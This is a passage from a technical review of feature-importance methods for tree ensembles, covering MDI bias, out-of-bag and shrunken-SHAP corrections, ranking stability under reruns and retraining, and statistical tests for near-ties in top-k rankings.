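Four patients have arbitrary ID numbers. By chance, the two with low numbers are ill and the two with high numbers are healthy. A tree that splits on the ID predicts illness for low numbers and gets all four patients right. A second set of four patients has one ill and one healthy patient on each side of the split. The table gives the ID's importance on both sets of patients, with variance as the measure of impurity.

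| Score | Training rows | New rows |
|---|---|---|
| MDI, in the form given below | 0.25 | 0 |
| Permutation importance (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean of SHAP value × outcome | 0.25 | 0 |

On the training rows, the ID has a high importance score under every method. On new rows, its MDI and permutation importance are no longer high, but its mean absolute SHAP value stays at 0.50. This is because the tree's predictions still depend on the ID as much as before, and SHAP doesn't take into account that they are now right only half the time.

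So computing SHAP on held-out rows doesn't test for this bias unless the score also uses the outcomes. The score in the last row of the table multiplies each SHAP value by the patient's outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy) before averaging, a weighting Loecher proposed in 2020. On out-of-bag rows of the Titanic data, this weighting removed the importance that SHAP had given to the passenger ID, while only separating out-of-bag from in-bag rows did not.

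The idea came from a new formula for MDI by Li and colleagues. Let $f_{T,j}(x_i)$ be the total change in the average outcome at the splits on feature $j$ as row $i$ passes down tree $T$, which is the contribution that TreeInterpreter reports. Then

$$\mathrm{MDI}(j,T)=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i}f_{T,j}(x_i)\,y_i$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome and the sum runs over the $n_T$ rows used to grow the tree. The contributions add up to zero over those rows, so MDI is the covariance between a feature's contributions and the outcomes. The trouble is that the algorithm chose the splits to make this covariance large on the same rows. Li and colleagues' corrected score, MDI-oob, uses the same formula on each tree's out-of-bag rows, where a noise feature's contributions should be unrelated to the outcomes.

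Recalculating the impurity decrease at each node from out-of-bag rows, a more obvious correction, fails because the decrease is still almost always positive. Splitting any group of rows in two nearly always reduces impurity a little, and these small decreases add up over a deep tree.

### Finding five relevant features among 50

Li and colleagues also designed a harder test, which later papers reused. It has 50 independent features, where feature $j$ takes the values 0 to $j$, so the first has two distinct values and the last has 51. Five relevant features come at random from the first ten, and the chance of a positive outcome is

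$$P(Y=1)=\mathrm{logistic}\Bigl(\tfrac{2}{5}\sum_{j\in S}\tfrac{X_j}{j}-1\Bigr)$$

where $S$ is the set of relevant features. Each score is judged by its AUC, which here is the probability that a random relevant feature scores higher than a random noise feature. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC near 0 means that the order is almost completely backwards.

| Simulation | MDI | SHAP | Permutation | Corrected score |
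|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, leaves of 1 or more rows | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.76 (MDI-oob) |
| Li and colleagues, leaves of 100 or more rows | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.75 (MDI-oob) |
| Loecher, 2020 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.92 (penalised Gini) |
| Loecher, 2023 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.89 (shrunken SHAP) |
| *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* | – | 0.82 | – | 0.83 (pessimistic SHAP) |

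Loecher's two rows probably come from the same set of runs, because every score that appears in both papers is identical. However, the earlier paper describes 1,000 observations and the later one 2,000.

With deep trees, MDI nearly reverses the correct order. Its AUC of 0.12 means that about 40 of the 45 noise features rank above a typical relevant one, so the MDI top five would consist almost entirely of noise. Any feature that list shared with another method's top five would therefore nearly always be noise. SHAP is less biased, but with an AUC of 0.55, its top five would also contain many noise features. None of these papers counted the overlap between the MDI and SHAP top fives, but a larger overlap would have meant more agreement on features that are irrelevant in the data.

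Permutation importance doesn't share the bias, but it didn't help in Li and colleagues' version of the simulation. They attribute this to the weak signal, since shuffling a relevant feature can't reduce accuracy much when the model isn't very accurate to begin with. Even someone who knew the true probabilities would predict only about 56% of outcomes correctly. Low overlap between the MDI and permutation rankings could therefore come from bias in the first and random error in the second, with neither ranking correct.

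The design is close to a worst case for MDI, which favors features with many values, because the relevant features all come from those with the fewest. If they came from those with the most, the same bias would make MDI look excellent. Li and colleagues ran a milder test on real measurements of 80 biomolecules at 3,912 places in the fruit fly genome. They chose five features to determine a simulated outcome and shuffled the others into noise. With deep trees, the AUCs for classification were 0.60 for MDI, 0.82 for SHAP, 0.54 for permutation importance and 0.87 for MDI-oob. When the outcome was numerical, MDI scored 0.71 and the other three scored at least 0.96.

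### Corrections that use unseen rows

The penalised Gini score in the table, from Loecher's 2020 paper, combines impurity on in-bag and out-of-bag rows. It adds a penalty when the share of positive outcomes at a node differs between the two sets, which tends to happen when a split has picked up noise. Loecher showed that MDI-oob is the same formula with different weights. The choice of weights matters a great deal. The best version also corrects for small nodes, and without that correction its AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.78.

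Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, correct MDI during training instead, with almost no extra computation. Their method builds on earlier work that added shuffled copies of the features to the data to estimate how much importance noise would receive. It removes the preference for features with many categories, but this doesn't make weak signals easier to find, and the method scored only 0.56 in Li and colleagues' deep-tree test and 0.68 in Loecher's.

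For SHAP, Loecher's 2023 correction compares two forests:

1. Split the data in half and train a forest on each half.
2. Use both forests to compute SHAP values for the rows in the second half. One forest has seen these rows and the other has not.
3. For each feature, fit a line that predicts the unseen-row SHAP values from the seen-row values.
4. Multiply the seen-row values by the slope of the line.

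A feature's real effect should appear in both forests, giving a high slope. If one forest has fitted noise, the other is unlikely to fit the same noise, so the slope should be near zero. In a 240-row version of Strobl and colleagues' simulation, where only the two-category feature affected the outcome, the SHAP values from one forest explained 91% of the variance in the other's for that feature, and 5% or less for each of the four noise features. An analyst can use the fit of these lines to check individual features without knowing which ones truly affect the outcome.

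In a single forest, out-of-bag rows can serve the same purpose without a second model. They also improve the plain SHAP ranking somewhat, although they didn't help with the four patients. In Loecher's 50-feature test, SHAP had an AUC of 0.56 on in-bag rows and 0.73 on out-of-bag rows. A likely reason is that errors add up on in-bag rows, where each tree's accidental splits tend to push the prediction towards the row's own outcome. On out-of-bag rows, those splits push in different directions, so the errors partly cancel when the forest averages its trees.

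*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* keeps the trees fixed and calculates how far each SHAP value could move if the leaves contained two more training rows of unknown class. It uses no unseen outcomes. The pessimistic score averages the smallest absolute value within each feature's range. This score falls most for features that rely on small leaves, since two extra rows can change a small leaf's prediction considerably.

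That paper's results also make it less clear which correction works best. Out-of-bag SHAP scored highest at 0.85, followed by the paper's own pessimistic score at 0.83, ordinary SHAP at 0.82 and Loecher's shrunken SHAP at 0.79. These are averages of only five repetitions, compared with Loecher's 100, so the differences could be due to chance. Ordinary SHAP may have started from a higher level because the researchers computed it on test rows, which Loecher's results suggest would help.

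A simpler check is to shuffle the suspicious column and retrain the model. In the Titanic data, passenger ID had the second-largest effect on one passenger's predicted survival, ahead of ticket class. When Loecher shuffled the IDs, their SHAP values barely changed, so the real IDs were no more useful to the forest than random numbers.

All of these corrections bring the ranking closer to which features matter in the data, but they can also make it a less accurate account of which features the model uses. The Titanic forest, for example, does use the passenger ID. If uncorrected SHAP and MDI both rank the ID near the top, their agreement correctly reflects the forest's reliance on it, even though the ID is unrelated to survival.

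## How far rankings move when the analysis is repeated

If a SHAP ranking and a LIME ranking of the same model share three of their top five features, the two mismatches could come from a difference between the methods or from LIME producing a different top five each time it is run. The overlap between two methods therefore means little until an analyst compares it with the overlap between repeated runs of each method.

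In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on the Adult Income data, using 12 features, and explained 120 predictions. Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band and explained the same predictions again. The LIME rankings before and after this change had a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.986 for each of six sets of bands. Two LIME runs on the original ages agreed less, with a median correlation of 0.944. With 12 features, 0.986 corresponds to two swaps of neighbouring features, while 0.944 means more movement than swapping all six pairs of neighbours, which would give 0.958.

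Banding the ages moved LIME's ranking less than rerunning LIME did, but it didn't make LIME more stable. The before-and-after comparisons used the same random seed, and so the same altered copies of each row, while the two runs on the original ages used different seeds. The median top-three overlap was perfect throughout, so most of the movement was lower in the lists. KernelSHAP was much steadier, with a median correlation of 0.997 between runs. All these figures are for single predictions, and a global ranking would average out some of the noise.

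A global ranking can change when the explainer samples randomly, when different rows are explained, or when the model is retrained. MDI is fixed once training ends, so only retraining affects it. Path-dependent TreeSHAP also depends on which rows are explained, but it does no random sampling. All three can affect permutation importance and LIME.

### Random sampling inside the explainer

Hwang and colleagues separated the model's randomness from the explainer's by using one seed for training and another for choosing the 100 background rows that SHAP uses to fill in unknown features. On datasets of 392 and 988 rows, changing the training seed usually altered the explanations of single predictions more than changing the background rows did. The background rows had the larger effect on two datasets of about 45,000 rows. A likely reason is that more data makes the model more stable, while a background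 sample of 100 rows stays just as noisy.

Rankings changed most for a neural network, whose top three features differed between runs in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the 49% rate to 19%. These rates probably overstate the problem for TreeSHAP, because the study used versions of SHAP that can also sample the sets of known features, which TreeSHAP doesn't do.

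Low variation between runs doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Some analysts replace the random background rows with K-means cluster centres. This almost removed the variation, but it also changed the quantity SHAP was estimating. For a single decision tree trained on credit data, the top three differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons using K-means centres and in 6% using random rows.

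### The rows explained

Even an exact calculation on a fixed model can give different rankings for different samples of rows. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) trained an XGBoost model on bike rentals with seven features and computed SHAP rankings for 1,000 samples of 50 rows. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples and another in 29.1%. The two differed in the order of month and whether it was a working day.

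Neuhof and Benjamini varied the number of rows and the number of shuffles used to compute permutation importance, with a known function in place of a trained model. The scores became steadier with more rows but hardly changed with more shuffles. An analyst who shuffles each column 100 times on one small test set could therefore report very little variation and still have an unreliable ranking.

### Retraining the model

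Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, used 47 features to predict whether shipments of medical supplies went by air or by land and sea. They repeated the analysis 20 times, each with a new training sample and a new model, and compared all 190 pairs of SHAP rankings. The average Jaccard index of the top five features was 0.76 for a random forest and 0.80 for gradient boosting. An average of 0.80 would arise if 40% of pairs had the same top five and the other 60% shared four features. For such a model, the rankings from two different methods that share four of their top five features may differ no more than SHAP rankings from repeated runs.

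Over all 47 features, the tree ensembles' Spearman correlations averaged only 0.76 to 0.79, because many features scored close to zero and their order was mostly noise. These figures combine all three sources of movement. Each repeat used KernelSHAP, which sampled the sets of known features, to explain only 100 test rows.

The study also averaged each model's scores over the 20 repeats and then compared different types of model. The mean top-five Jaccard index between pairs of models was 0.44. Averaging removes much of the random variation, so most of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between the models.

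Other studies found the top of the ranking very stable. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), random-forest SHAP rankings from different training seeds had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.990 on elite football data. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared 100 models of credit card default. The leading feature ranked first in 96 and second in the other four, but features in the middle of the ranking moved much more.

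Feature rankings are less predictable after retraining when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that 41% of feature pairs had an unstable order under TreeSHAP, compared with 91% under permutation importance. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable under SHAP, 175 (97%) were also unstable under permutation importance. The paper cites this overlap as evidence that correlation between features causes the instability under both methods. But with 91% of all pairs unstable under permutation importance, about 164 of the 180 would be expected to overlap by chance. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' reversal rates is better evidence.

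Changing the seed doesn't always test stability. Yasodhara, Asgarian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Trustworthiness of Tree Ensemble Explainability Methods*, found that XGBoost rankings were identical under different seeds and traced this to the order of the columns. When ten features carried the same information, XGBoost gave all the importance to the first column in all 30 runs. Shuffling the columns partly reduced this effect. The identical rankings therefore reflected a fixed way of breaking ties and were no reason to prefer the chosen feature.

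Changing hyperparameters, such as the number and depth of trees, was a harder test of stability. On a forest fire dataset with 12 features, rankings before and after the change had an average correlation of about 0.9 for SHAP and 0.6 for gain. SHAP was at least as stable as gain in most comparisons, though its advantage was clear mainly for XGBoost.

The same study reports low accuracy on simulated data. With five features and no added noise, gain ranked the correct feature first in 44% of runs and SHAP in 50%. The correct order was based on coefficient size, which is questionable because the features had different spreads. Some were uniform between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29, while others were binary, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. A coefficient of 5 on an evenly split binary feature has as much effect as a coefficient of 8.7 on a uniform one. Some of the apparent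 errors may therefore have been correct rankings.

### Testing for near-ties

Two features are nearly tied when the gap between their scores is small compared with the uncertainty of that gap. Suppose SHAP gives the following scores for a model with seven features, and each score has a standard error of 0.02 from the choice of rows.

| Feature | SHAP score | Observed rank | Ranks that can't be ruled out |
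|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.41 | 2 | 2–4 |
| C | 0.40 | 3 | 2–4 |
| D | 0.38 | 4 | 2–4 |
| E | 0.25 | 5 | 5–6 |
| F | 0.24 | 6 | 5–6 |
| G | 0.08 | 7 | 7 |

If the errors are independent, the standard error of a difference is $\sqrt{0.02^2+0.02^2}=0.028$. B leads C by 0.01, about a third of a standard error, and leads D by 0.03, about one standard error. D leads E by 0.13, or 4.6 standard errors. The data therefore separate B, C and D from the other features, but not from each other.

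The last column follows the method of Neuhof and Benjamini, which tests every pair of features and adjusts for the number of tests. With $p$ features, and rank 1 the most important, the interval for feature $j$ runs from

$$1+\#\{i:\ i \text{ scores significantly higher than } j\}$$

to

$$p-\#\{i:\ i \text{ scores significantly lower than } j\}$$

For C, one feature is significantly higher and three are significantly lower, so its rank is between 2 and 4. The method uses paired tests, which compare two features' SHAP values row by row, so it doesn't need the features' errors to be independent. It assumes that the rows are independent and that the paired test is accurate for their distribution. Under these assumptions, there is at least a 90% chance that all the 90% confidence intervals contain the true ranks, meaning the ranks the same model and method would give with unlimited rows.

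In most of Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the intervals were all correct nearly 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. But the method failed in a simulation where the average SHAP scores depended on a few rows with extreme values. With 3,000 rows, the 90% intervals were all correct in only 14% of repeats under the better of two adjustments, and in 1% under the other. For such data, they recommend replacing the t-test with a robust test.

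On the bike rental data, a sample of 50 rows was enough to settle the first two and last two ranks. Temperature could be third or fourth, working day third to fifth, and month fourth or fifth. The same method can measure uncertainty from retraining, with one set of scores from each retrained model, but it handles only one source of uncertainty at a time.

In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) use more powerful tests to check the order of the features and the membership of the top $k$ separately. Their order test starts at the top and checks whether each feature's true score is higher than those of all the features below it, stopping at the first failure. Their set test checks whether the observed top $k$ features are the true top $k$, in any order, for a $k$ chosen in advance. Both tests assume that the scores are unbiased, normally distributed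 and independent, with known variances. Under these assumptions, if the analyst sets the error rate at 5%, each test has at most a 5% chance of confirming something false.

In the example, the order test confirms only that A is first, because it can't separate B from C. The set test confirms the top four (largest p-value about 0.02), but not the top three or the top five. If the true gap between B and C is 0.01, separating them would take about 31 times as many rows.

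Goldwasser and Hooker tried the tests on SHAP explanations of single predictions by neural networks. In repeated runs, the error rates stayed within the chosen limits, but the tests often confirmed very little. On the German credit data, with the error rate limited to 5%, the tests couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions.

*Top-$k$ Feature Importance Ranking* criticises these tests because importance scores are rarely normal and independent. Its method, RAMPART, trains many small models on random subsets of the rows and features, averages the resulting ranks, drops the lower-ranked half of the features and repeats. RAMPART recovers the correct top-$k$ order with high probability if it trains enough models, the top $k$ contains no ties, and the more important of two features usually ranks higher when both are in the same subset. In simulations with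 500 features, ten of them relevant, it ranked the leading features more accurately than MDI, SHAP or permutation importance.

RAMPART doesn't solve the problem of near-ties in an existing model. If B, C and D are exactly tied, the guarantee doesn't apply, but the method still ranks them. In the simulations, each small model also used only ten features, so the ranking describes patterns in the data more than the behaviour of any tree ensemble an analyst has already trained.

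### Near-ties and the cut-off at k

Suppose permutation importance ranks the seven features in the order A, C, D, B, F, E, G. The next table compares this list with the SHAP list. It also shows the average overlap between two SHAP runs on different rows, assuming B, C and D are truly tied and so are E and F.

| $k$ | Non-exact, SHAP and permutation | Non-exact, two SHAP runs | Exact, SHAP and permutation | Exact, two SHAP runs |
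|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.33 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

SHAP and permutation importance put different features at each of ranks 2, 3 and 4. Two runs of SHAP would also disagree at all three ranks a third of the time, so these mismatches don't show that the methods differ.

B's presence in both top fives is more informative. B scores 0.17 above F, the first feature outside SHAP's top five. That gap is six standard errors of the difference, so a different sample of rows would almost certainly keep B in the SHAP list. If permutation importance had clearly excluded B, that would have been a real disagreement between the two methods. B's inclusion is modest evidence of agreement, because a random top five from seven features would include B 71% of the time.

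Near-ties are still a problem when non-exact matches are counted. At $k=5$ the cut-off falls between E and F, so SHAP includes E and permutation importance includes F. Two SHAP runs would differ in the same way half the time. This is the weakness in Di Martino and colleagues' argument from small gaps. At $k=3$ the cut-off falls among B, C and D, and the overlap is again incomplete.

The overlap is perfect at $k=4$ and $k=6$, where SHAP's scores drop sharply. Reporting overlap at several values of $k$ therefore shows where it dips and whether a near-tie could explain the dip.

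### A reporting procedure

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a sequence of checks for explanations of single predictions. The analyst confirms that both methods explain the same output and the same features, compares their settings for unknown features, and measures each method's approximation error against a run with more samples. Two methods truly disagree only if their results still differ after these checks. Taken strictly, this would rule out comparing SHAP with MDI, since they measure different quantities. Top-$k$ comparisons are often used to test whether different quantities lead to the same features, so the check on approximation error is the most useful one for them.

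For global rankings of tree ensembles, the evidence above supports the following procedure.

1. Choose the methods, their settings, several values of $k$ and the number of repeats before seeing any results. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid if the analyst keeps adding runs until a gap becomes significant.
2. For a claim about one trained model, keep the model and repeat the explanations with new rows and new explainer seeds. For a claim about what models trained on such data rely on, also retrain on resampled data, with the columns in random order.
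3. For each $k$, report how many features each method shares with itself, averaged over pairs of runs.
4. For each $k$, report how many features the two methods share, using different runs for the two methods, and give the chance overlap beside it.
5. For each feature, report its range of ranks and the share of runs in which it reaches the top $k$.

Two methods applied to the same model and rows share some random variation that two runs of one method don't, so the overlap between the methods can be higher than either method's overlap with itself. This is why Step 4 uses different runs and why Patel's comparison needed care.

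With independent runs, the comparison has an exact meaning. Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the probabilities that feature $j$ is in the top $k$ under methods A and B. On average, two runs of A share $W_A=\sum_j a_j^2$ features, two runs of B share $W_B=\sum_j b_j^2$, and a run of A shares $W_{AB}=\sum_j a_jb_j$ with a run of B. Therefore

$$\frac{W_A+W_B}{2}-W_{AB}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_j(a_j-b_j)^2$$

The difference between the average overlap within methods and the overlap between them is zero only if each feature is as likely to appear in one method's list as in the other's. Suppose two SHAP runs share an average of 4.4 of their top five features and two permutation importance runs share 3.8, for a mean of 4.1. An overlap of 3.9 between the methods would then indicate little disagreement beyond the variation between runs, while an overlap of 2.5 would show a clear difference. Runs that resample the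 same dataset aren't fully independent, so small differences are weak evidence that the methods disagree.

For step 5, Hwang and colleagues provide a template that lists each feature's median score, range of ranks and number of appearances in the top three across five runs. Features that rank in the top three in at least four runs form the "stable core". No feature met that standard for one loan applicant, whom a neural network classed as a bad credit risk with 94% probability, while three features met it for the median applicant in the same data.
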